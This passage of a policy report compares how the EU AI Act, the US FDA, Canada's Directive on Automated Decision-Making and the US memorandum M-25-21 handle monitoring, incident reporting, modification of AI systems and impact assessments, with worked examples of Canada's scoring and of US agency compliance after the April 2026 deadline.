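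Where relevant, monitoring must cover how a system interacts with other AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives an example from a hospital with four systems in a chain. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarm. The first provider then recalibrates its model on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for older people. This slightly changes what a "high-risk" score means, so the ward alarm may work less well even though the ward system itself hasn't changed. If each provider monitored only its own product, both could miss the cause.

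### Serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider must report a *serious incident* to the authority in the country where it happened. The term covers a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An incident counts even if the system contributed to it only indirectly.

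| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach that harms people across several EU countries | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |

These deadlines are maximums, and the provider must normally report as soon as it finds that a link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first and add details later. It must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

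A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. Delay could cause trouble for both the deployer and the provider, because the provider's reporting period can run from the day the deployer became aware of the incident. If the ambulance service learned on 5 March that the software had misranked a caller who died, and told the provider on 12 March, the provider might have only three days left to report the death.

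Deaths are easier to report than discrimination because a death happens on a particular date and usually leads to questions. A hiring tool that unlawfully ranks women lower may do so for years before anyone compares the figures. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes both deaths and unlawful discrimination, but the deadline for reporting discrimination only starts once somebody notices it, so reporting can't replace monitoring.

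Articles 72 and 73 formally began to apply in August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems. The provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet, so neither article should have any practical effect before December 2027. The Omnibus also redirects reports to the AI Office for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

### What counts as a substantial modification

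A *conformity assessment* is the formal check that a system meets the Act's high-risk requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does it alone. A *substantial modification* is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

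After a substantial modification, the law treats the system as new and requires another conformity assessment. But the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, allows a manufacturer to reuse tests and documents for anything the change didn't affect. If the software firm added a new language to its call-ranking system, it would have to test calls in that language and check that the others still worked, but it might not need to repeat its study of how dispatchers read the screen.

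The word "affects" is unclear, because almost any update alters a system's accuracy a little. If every such change counted as affecting compliance, providers would be reassessing constantly. CERRE proposes that a change count when it creates a new or greater risk, or when it significantly affects performance, bias or robustness. It also recommends lists of changes that do and don't qualify, like those that EU officials have published for medical device software. The Commission was still working on its guidelines when CERRE published the paper in June 2026.

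If a system continues to learn after release, changes that its provider settled in the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this plan has to be. A provider that assesses its own system could be tempted to plan for nearly everything. In principle it would then have to show that the system complied across the whole range of planned changes, which is expensive to do properly. It might instead write a broad plan and do very little testing, and a regulator might not discover this until something went wrong.

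### Three changes to a hiring tool

CERRE applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The vendor has assessed the tool for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer or the vendor then makes various changes.

The most common change is routine retraining. The retailer's human resources department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the results for different groups may change. Suppose, using invented figures, that the vendor's original plan allowed retraining as long as accuracy stayed above 85% and the gap between men's and women's selection rates stayed below 5 percentage points. A new version with 87% accuracy and a gap of 3 points would be a planned change. A version with 90% accuracy and a gap of 8 points would fall outside the plan and would probably be a substantial modification,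 despite its higher accuracy.

The plan should measure the gap against a fixed limit or the version the vendor first assessed. If it only required each version to stay within 1 point of the last one, eight retrainings could widen the gap by 8 points without breaking the rule. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though it notes that this would mean more work for companies.

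In the second change, the retailer applies the tool to a new group of people by using it for all its vacancies, including managers and accountants, without altering the software. CERRE treats this as ambiguous, because the tool still does the same job within the same entry in Annex III. But the Act defines the intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use that the provider has set out. The vendor assessed the tool for entry-level shop work, and its tests provide very little evidence of how the tool performs for accountants, so the change is probably substantial. If the vendor had described the purpose as "all jobs in retail", the same change would need no new assessment, but the vendor would have had to test the tool on those jobs before release.

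A new purpose is the clearest case of substantial modification. The retailer uses the tool to decide which employees to promote, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Annex III mentions promotion separately from recruitment, and the vendor never tested the tool on such data. CERRE concludes that these changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless they were foreseen in the first assessment.

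Smaller adjustments can be just as hard to classify. The retailer might use the vendor's settings page to change how much weight the tool gives to experience. A good plan would specify which settings are safe. The vendor might also replace the tool's language model with a newer one, which could suddenly change every ranking. If the vendor first tries the new version on a random selection of real applicants, it is unclear whether this is still testing or whether a modified system is already in use.

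### When a deployer becomes the provider

Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The retailer with the promotion tool would take over risk management, testing, documentation, monitoring and the new conformity assessment. Few human resources departments could do this without help. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, an organisation can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, or by changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

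The same test applies to a company that *fine-tunes* a system (trains it further on its own data). The vendor remains the provider if the fine-tuning stays within the vendor's plan, but the company becomes the provider if the fine-tuning goes beyond that plan and affects compliance. The amount of technical work doesn't determine who the provider is. A firm that connects a general-purpose chatbot to its recruitment software and uses it to rank CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never alters the model.

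A company that gives all its staff a chatbot is harder to classify. Some recruiters use it to summarise CVs, and a few ask it to compare candidates. If such casual use were enough to make an employer a provider, thousands might become providers without realising it. If it weren't, an employer could avoid the Act by having its recruiters prompt the chatbot to do what a hiring tool does automatically. AI agents complicate this because an agent might start screening candidates as a step in a larger task that nobody thought of as recruitment.

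The original vendor stops being the provider of the modified system, but it must help the new provider. The Omnibus specifies that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It also allows fines for vendors that refuse. A vendor is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The Act doesn't appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification, so the vendor may not know that anyone needs its help.

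CERRE wants the definition to exclude routine updates, because companies might otherwise delay improvements to avoid the paperwork. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, although CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content. The concern about delays is still reasonable, particularly for updates that correct a fault.

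### Systems released before the rules apply

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, the cut-off is the date the high-risk rules start, which is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Older commentary may give an earlier date. For example, Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, from June 2026, gives 2 August 2026 for these systems.

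The exemption applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same tool for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor that releases a similar tool two days later must meet all of them from the start. The wording also covers deployers, so a bank that uses an exempt credit-scoring tool would apparently not need to carry out a rights assessment.

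Systems intended for public authorities get only a temporary exemption. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. An ambulance service that installed its software in October 2027 would have almost three years to prepare. The stricter rule makes sense because people often can't avoid a public authority's decision, but it doesn't protect people applying for jobs with private employers.

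The exemption gives vendors a reason to release systems before the deadline. A hiring tool, for example, could stay outside the Act indefinitely, according to the blog humanxai (2026). The exemption may also discourage vendors from improving exempt tools. If a vendor discovers that its tool is biased, fixing it might require a redesign, which could bring the tool under the full requirements. Leaving the bias in place would be cheaper, unless a court or a customer intervened.

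There are decent arguments for some exemption. Providers of older systems may no longer have the training records that the Act requires, and a sudden deadline could force useful systems off the market. The advantage of exemption should also shrink with time, because most AI systems need retraining to stay accurate. According to the Act's original preamble, a significant change means much the same as a substantial modification. But an exempt system may never have had a first assessment, so nobody can check whether the provider planned a change. It is also unclear whether a new purpose would count as a significant change if the design stayed the same. Regulators will need to settle both points, or some providers will interpret them in their own favour.

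### Approving changes in advance: US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles updates differently. It traditionally assesses a medical device at one point in time, so later changes generally need a new submission, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. In 2019 the agency proposed letting manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device instead, and Congress put the idea into law in 2022. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without another application, according to an FDA presentation.

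The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's current guidance for AI. As *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* summarises the requirements, a plan has three parts:

1. a **description of modifications**, which lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make
2. a **modification protocol**, which sets out how it will make and test them, and the results they must achieve
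3. an **impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes

The developers of Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, for example, retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised along with the original product. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the plan's conditions. The new version had to meet the same targets as the old one for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for any subgroup they examined. These conditions prevent a company from lowering its standards after seeing the results.

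Few manufacturers use the plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. The researchers looked for the three parts of a plan and for arrangements for notifying users, and found all four in 72% of cases. The list of modifications was the most common element, at 90%, and the impact assessment was the least common.

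*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 plans among 168 devices (16.7%). Those 28 would be nearly two thirds of all the plans Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the two studies probably counted plans or devices differently. In both studies, more than four fifths of devices had no plan.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that manufacturers face barriers nobody has identified. One barrier may be that a plan only helps with changes a company can predict. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, add that in the United States a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. They welcome a Commission proposal to bring such plans into EU medical device law, but warn that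 the plans can't cover systems that keep learning in unexpected ways. One of the five researchers works for Philips, which makes medical devices.

Freyer and colleagues also report that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers in Europe to sell devices with a model that never changes. This avoids a substantial modification, but the model may become less accurate over time. Planned changes could help in both the EU and the United States, which differ mainly in who approves the plan. In the United States, the FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. For most Annex III systems in the EU, the provider writes and approves the plan itself. A European hiring-tool vendor can therefore move faster than an American device maker, but applicants have less assurance that anyone independent has checked the limits the vendor set.

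## Canada and the United States: rules for governments' own AI systems

Governments use AI to help decide who may enter the country, who receives a benefit and who gets a public-sector job. Canada and the United States control this use through orders from the centre of government to its departments. Canada's order dates from 2019 and uses a scored questionnaire to sort systems into four levels. The American order, from April 2025, requires agencies to stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet a list of minimum practices, and it doesn't use scores. Neither order needed a legislative vote, so a government can revise or withdraw it quickly.

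### Which decisions Canada's directive covers

The Treasury Board, a committee of Canadian ministers that sets management rules for the federal government, launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019. New systems have had to comply since April 2020. The board has amended the directive three times, most recently on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

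The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the law that created it. National security systems are also exempt, though the guide asks departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can.

A system falls under the directive if it makes or supports an *administrative decision*, meaning a decision that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Suppose a department uses a machine-learning model to read disability benefit applications and recommend approval or refusal to an officer. The directive applies even though the officer always decides, because the model influences the decision. It would also apply if the software only summarised each file. It wouldn't apply to a simple check that applicants are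 at least 18, if the regulations clearly set that age, because the check doesn't replace anyone's judgement.

The directive also covers systems that don't use AI. A set of rules that officials wrote from their own experience can count as an automated decision system, so a department can't avoid the directive by using older technology. Pilot projects also count once their results affect real applicants.

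A department must make a new assessment when it significantly modifies a system, for example by upgrading its analytical capabilities, using it on a different group of people or using it for another service. It doesn't need one for security patches, routine maintenance or retraining that doesn't significantly affect how the model works. The department judges what is significant, so it could treat the retraining of a benefits model as insignificant without checking whether the model now refuses benefits to more people with mental illnesses.

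### From answers to an impact level

The department must complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the directive's questionnaire, at the start of the design phase. It must complete the questionnaire again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system it built, and must publish the final results. After that, it reviews the assessment on a schedule it sets and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

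The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Answers to the risk questions earn points, which add up to a *raw impact score* of at most 169. The table shows the maximum for each area and invented scores for the benefits model.

| Area | Maximum | Benefits model | Main reason for the score |
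|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 14 | The applicants are disabled people |
| System | 17 | 9 | An outside firm developed the model |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | Its recommendations are hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 2 | The decision concerns a benefit |
| Impact | 52 | 31 | A wrong refusal could leave someone without income for months |
| Data | 55 | 28 | Applications contain health records |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **93** | |

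The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. They can earn up to 77 points, but these points have no effect until the department reaches 80% of the maximum, or 61.6. It can then deduct 15% from the raw score:

- **current score = raw score**, if the mitigation score is below 80% of the maximum
- **current score = 0.85 × raw score**, if the mitigation score is 80% or more

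The current score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, sets the impact level:

| Level | Impact | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

If the department earns 50 mitigation points, or 65% of the maximum, it gets no deduction and its current score is 93. That is 55% of 169, which puts the model in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the current score would be 0.85 × 93 = 79.05, or 47%, and the model would be in Level II.

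The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its raw score is not far above the bottom of its level. A Level III system drops to Level II if its raw score is below roughly 59%, and a Level IV system drops to Level III if its raw score is below roughly 88%. A system with the maximum raw score would have 85% after the deduction and stay in Level IV.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a simpler case, a system for managing employment insurance work that was assessed with an older version of the questionnaire. The system had a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30, so the department received no deduction. It was rated Level I, which at the time required neither peer review nor notice to the people affected.

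### What each level requires

Some duties are the same at every level. The department must consult its lawyers early, test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch, monitor the outcomes on a schedule, and tell people how to challenge a decision. It must also publish the assessment and information on how well the system works. The directive doesn't set a pass mark for the tests.

Other duties become stricter as the level rises. The table is based on the draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The wording the Treasury Board adopted in June 2025 may differ in places.

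| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | The system may decide, but staff can override it | As in Level I | A person makes the final decision | As in Level III |
| Notice | In plain language, wherever people use the service | As in Level I | Also directs people to an explanation of the system | As in Level III |
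| Explanation | General, on a website | Also individual reasons for a refusal | As in Level II | As in Level II |
| Study of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

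The previous version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in 2023, required no notice at Level I and no specific approval at Levels I and II. The draft therefore strengthened requirements most at the lower levels. But it also proposed dropping a duty to release government-owned source code, on the grounds that no other federal rule still required this.

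The highest level requires more safeguards but doesn't prohibit anything. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses. Its examples included police action based only on a predicted probability of crime, and collecting images from the internet to build a facial recognition database.

Peer review is the main outside check. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks reviewers to begin by comparing the department's answers with the evidence and confirming the impact level. If the answers are wrong, reviewers should go no further until the department has dealt with the errors. They then examine the data, the model, its fairness, security and other matters. At Level IV, they must produce at least two independent reports.

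The department chooses its own reviewers and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. The guide recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. A department can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons, so a critical review can embarrass the department but can't stop the launch.

### Can a department lower its own level?

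A department can lower its level by leaving risks uninvestigated, because the Treasury Board Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on the risk questions a department benefits from not knowing. If the benefits department didn't know where some of its training data came from, and so scored 10 points fewer, its raw score would fall from 93 to 83.

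| Answers | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 93 | 50 | 93 (55%) | III |
| Mitigation just below the threshold | 93 | 61 | 93 (55%) | III |
| Mitigation just above the threshold | 93 | 62 | 79 (47%) | II |
| Ten points' worth of unknown risks | 83 | 50 | 83 (49%) | II |

The problem is worst at the start of a project, when many answers are unknown. The department uses the first assessment to plan safeguards and consultation, so a level that is too low could shape the whole design. The second assessment should correct the score, but by then changes are more expensive. A safer rule would give an unknown risk the highest score until the department found the answer.

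The mitigation threshold creates a different problem, because credit for some safeguards can remove the need for others. A department with 61 points has a good reason to look for one more, and the easiest way to get it may be another document that does little for applicants. In the example, that point moves the system to Level II, where an assistant deputy minister can approve it. The department also no longer needs an officer to make the final decision, even though that is the safeguard most likely to catch a wrong refusal.

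There is a reasonable case for giving some credit for good safeguards. The credit gives departments more reason to adopt them early, and a well-managed system probably poses less risk than a badly managed one. The 15% limit also prevents a department from using mitigation to turn a very high score into a low one. But the credit would work better if it reduced paperwork and left human decisions in place.

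A department can also repeat the questionnaire until it gets the result it wants. The older online version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, told users to run it as many times as they needed. Repeated runs help a department compare designs and could lead it to choose the less risky one. They also show which answers are keeping the impact level high.

Publication and peer review discourage false answers, because the answers may become public and a reviewer may spot the errors. But systems at Level I need no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores a system at Level I avoids the check most likely to find the mistake. An outside check on the score would be most useful at the boundary between Levels I and II. The Secretariat can ask for evidence, and it could check a random sample of Level I assessments each year.

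### One total can hide a grave harm

The questionnaire adds a project's scores from all areas into one total. The impact area contributes at most 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the data area. A system with the maximum score in the impact and decision areas and zero in every other area would have 60 points, or 36%. This would place it at Level II, where a system may make decisions without direct human involvement.

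Such an extreme case is unlikely, because systems that make serious decisions usually handle sensitive data as well. But simple systems can also do grave harm. Suppose Canada's foreign ministry used a few rules to decide which citizens in a war zone got a seat on an evacuation flight. The rules would use only location and nationality, and anyone could understand them.

| Area | Invented score |
|---|---|
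| Project | 8 |
| System | 4 |
| Algorithm | 2 |
| Decision | 2 |
| Impact | 40 |
| Data | 12 |
| **Total** | **68 (40%)** |

The system is in Level II although a mistake could kill someone. The directive's description of Level IV, which refers to irreversible effects, fits this case much better, but the score decides the level. The questionnaire's items on reversibility and duration contribute only a few of the many points, and a low score for data can cancel them out.

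The Turing Institute's risk index for HUDERIA also added scores, but it rated each harm separately, so a fatal mistake would at least have been listed on its own. Canada could keep its questionnaire and set a minimum level for some systems. For instance, any system that could cause death or other irreversible harm could start at Level III, whatever its total score. Until then, there would be human review only if the ministry chose to add it.

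With a single total, two officials who give the same answers get the same result, and outsiders can check the arithmetic, which they can't do with HUDERIA's final method. The total also reflects combinations of moderate problems that an assessor looking only for the worst harm might miss. Setting a minimum level for grave harms would preserve these advantages.

### Four reviews and thin evidence on compliance

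The directive requires a review every two years, and each one has responded to problems with the last version.

| Review | Main result |
|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Amendments in April 2021 on transparency and quality assurance |
| 2021–22 | New guidance on how to interpret the requirements |
| 2022–23 | Amendments in April 2023 on scope, explanations, bias testing, data governance and peer review |
| 2024–25 | Amendments in June 2025 on transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring |

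The version of the directive that the Government of Canada (2021) published covered only services to people outside government. A 2023 review extended it to protect federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so a department that filters job applications with AI must now assess the tool. The review also added questions about why a department wanted automation at all and how it might affect disabled people.

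The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. The added questions may reveal more risks, but they also make each answer count for less in the total.

It is hard to know how many departments follow the rules. According to the Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck*, the requirements apply only when automation affects people's legal rights, interests or privileges, so a count of all federal AI projects wouldn't show how many assessments there should be.

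The government seems to have lacked a full list of its AI systems. It assembled its first register, published in November 2025, from published assessments, answers to parliamentary questions, access-to-information requests and other existing records. If every department had published every assessment the directive requires, officials would have had less reason to search old information requests, though they would still have needed other sources for systems outside the directive's scope.

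Departments also don't always seem to keep assessments up to date. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* reports that people consulted for it thought the government handled periodic reviews and consultation inconsistently. In response, officials planned to require regular revision of published assessments and to check whether departments met the transparency rules.

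Two years later, the first aim of the fourth review was to "increase and verify" compliance. Officials proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system meets the directive, and that the Secretariat receive the summary before launch. The Secretariat would also publish an annual overview. Under the proposals, departments would record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. Unlike a count of published forms, such records could eventually show whether the assessments prevent harm.

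Some departments seem to return to their assessments after releasing them, but the evidence is weak. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists an assessment of a model that helps decide applications to extend study permits. The immigration department released it in November 2025 and modified the record in March 2026. An older assessment, for some work permits, dates from November 2023, and its record was modified in November 2024. A modified record may contain a new assessment or only a spelling correction.

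### The American definition of "high-impact"

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21, sets the current rules for US agencies. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Most of the document is about using more AI. It covers executive agencies, including independent regulators, but it doesn't apply to national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from its rules on high-impact AI.

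AI is *high-impact* if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on people's civil rights, their access to housing, jobs or government services, their health, and critical infrastructure. A system can be high-impact even if a person checks every decision.

The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that count as high-impact unless the agency decides otherwise. They include medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign travellers, and deciding who receives a federal benefit. An official who believes a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must publish a summary of the decision, and OMB can ask to see it.

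Suppose a US agency bought the Canadian benefits model. If officers nearly always followed its recommendations, the agency would struggle to deny that the model was a principal basis for its decisions. If the software only summarised each file, the agency could argue that it was not a principal basis, even though a summary that left out an important medical report could lead to a refusal. In Canada, both versions would need an assessment. The American definition also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would not cover the evacuation system.

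M-25-21 is narrower, but one serious effect is enough to make a system high-impact, and a low score for data can't cancel that out. Its disadvantage is that it has only two categories. A tool that helps decide on a small loan is subject to the same minimum practices as one that helps diagnose cancer, although under the memorandum agencies should keep their efforts proportionate to the risk.

### The minimum practices

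Agencies must follow seven practices for high-impact AI:

1. **Testing before deployment.** The agency tests the system in a way that reflects how people will really use it, and plans how to reduce the risks. If the supplier won't share the model, the agency can send it queries and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and ask for the results.
2. **An impact assessment.** The agency completes this before deployment and updates it periodically.
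3. **Monitoring.** The agency looks for harm, unexpected events, and changes in the system, its data or the way staff use it.
4. **Training.** Staff who use the system learn how to interpret its output and manage its risks.
5. **Human oversight.** The system should also have a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Appeals.** People affected by a decision can ask for a timely human review and appeal, when appropriate. An existing appeals process can serve this purpose.
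7. **Feedback.** Users and the public can comment on the system, where appropriate, and the agency uses their comments in its decisions.

The impact assessment must cover the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. The agency must also consider what would happen if it didn't use AI, and compare the system with its existing process. The EU's rights assessment doesn't require such a comparison.

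Somebody who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, but this person works for the same agency. The official who accepts the risk then signs the assessment, which makes it clear who was responsible if something goes wrong. Under the memorandum, agencies should give this power to officials at the "lowest appropriate level", whereas Canada's directive requires more senior approval as the risk increases. The American approach is faster, and a junior official may know the system better, but may also find it harder to refuse a project that the head of the agency wants.

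A *significant modification* is a change to the system or its setting that alters the system's impact so much that earlier tests, training or documents would mislead people. This definition is more useful than a list of technical changes because it also covers cases where an agency starts using an unaltered tool for something more serious. The impact assessment must set out how the agency will reassess and test the system after such a change.

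### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

Under M-25-21, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. This duty is the strongest part of the memorandum. Canada's directive relies mainly on peer review and approval before launch, whereas M-25-21 also specifies what happens to a running system that doesn't comply.

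After a written risk assessment, the chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must confirm it every year. The agency must publish a summary.

The first ground could apply if a hospital would otherwise have to withdraw a reliable alarm because the paperwork was late. The second is riskier, because almost any agency could describe its work as critical. Annual confirmation makes it harder for a temporary waiver to become permanent, and publication lets outsiders question the reasons.

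The American memorandum exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer approves them. People should be able to opt in and out where possible, and agencies should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. Canadian departments would have to complete an assessment before any pilot that affected real people. The American exemption makes it easier to discover that a tool doesn't work, but a person who wrongly loses a benefit during a pilot is no better off than one who loses it afterward. The memorandum also doesn't define "limited", so an agency might extend a pilot for years.

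Enforcement is up to OMB and the agencies. The memorandum states that it creates no rights for the public, so an applicant probably couldn't go to court just because an agency skipped a test. The applicant would have to rely on another law, such as a ban on discrimination.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the new memorandum combines the earlier one's separate categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one.

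The merger removed some protections that had applied only to rights-impacting AI, though a single category is simpler and many systems affect both rights and safety. M-24-10 had required agencies to consult affected communities, to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and to let them opt out where practicable. Under M-25-21, agencies are to accept feedback where appropriate, but they have no general duty to notify. The lack of notice weakens the right of appeal, because people who don't know that AI was involved are less likely to ask for the right kind of review.

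Much of the rest survived, including impact assessments, testing, monitoring, human oversight, waivers and the duty to stop. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, sees this continuity as a sign that such safeguards have widespread support. Because these rules carried over, agencies had about two years to prepare for the 2026 deadline.

### After the April 2026 deadline

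Many agencies had not finished when the deadline passed. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on inquiries to 28 agencies and their published inventories.

| Agency | What FedScoop found after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Entries for all required practices on 90 deployed high-impact uses; four other uses retired or moved back to an earlier stage |
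| Labor | One high-impact use, with all practices reported as complete |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring rules unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | One high-impact use retired; no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed high-impact use that didn't yet meet every requirement; another use reclassified |
| Energy | Two deployed uses reclassified as not high-impact |
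| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory and no reply |

The deadline seems to have had some effect. Veterans Affairs took four AI uses out of service, at least temporarily, and Labor said it had paused or ended any use that didn't meet the standards. A voluntary framework would have given them less reason to do so.

Not all agencies seem to have followed the duty to stop using non-compliant AI. The Environmental Protection Agency told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its systems and would take corrective action as necessary. On a literal reading of the memorandum, the agency should already have stopped its non-compliant use or obtained a waiver. NASA's spokesperson said that its system had the proper safeguards, but the agency's own inventory listed two practices as incomplete. It is less clear whether the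 State Department fell short, because the memorandum requires appeals only when appropriate.

An agency can avoid the requirements more easily by reclassifying a system than by complying with them. The two Energy Department uses were general office assistants, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They may never have been a principal basis for serious decisions, so reclassifying them could be correct. The new classification could become wrong if a manager started using the assistant to decide which employees to promote, and an agency that doesn't monitor the tool might not notice.

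Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a tool that searches documents for lessons from earlier work. The department had waived the independent review even though it classified the tool as not high-impact, which meant it didn't need a waiver. The low number might mean that agencies can meet the requirements, or that they prefer to reclassify a system or leave a gap in the inventory.

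The most worrying gap was at the Department of Homeland Security, because its officers use an AI app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by searching a biometric database. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, didn't accept this as an excuse, since the agency had known about the deadline for a year.

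The inventories show which fields agencies filled in, but they contain little evidence of how well the agencies did the work. Veterans Affairs reported on 90 systems, including some that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. A completed entry doesn't include how many patients were in the test or how many cancers the system missed. An auditor would need the test plans and results, but FedScoop relied mainly on the inventories and the agencies' own statements.

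Agencies were still reporting under M-25-21 in April 2026, the latest date for which its status is clear. The memorandum has no expiry date, and agencies are to publish compliance plans under it every two years until 2036. But M-24-10 lasted only about a year before a new administration replaced it, and a later OMB director could replace M-25-21 just as easily.

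## Colorado and New York City: assessing automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing

Colorado and New York City wrote assessment duties for private companies as well, whereas Canada's directive and the American memorandum bind only government bodies. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required many employers, lenders and landlords to assess their AI systems every year. In May 2026 the state passed a replacement that requires no impact assessment. New York City's Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion tools. The city has enforced it since July 2023, so there is some evidence on whether companies obey it.

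### What Colorado's 2024 act required

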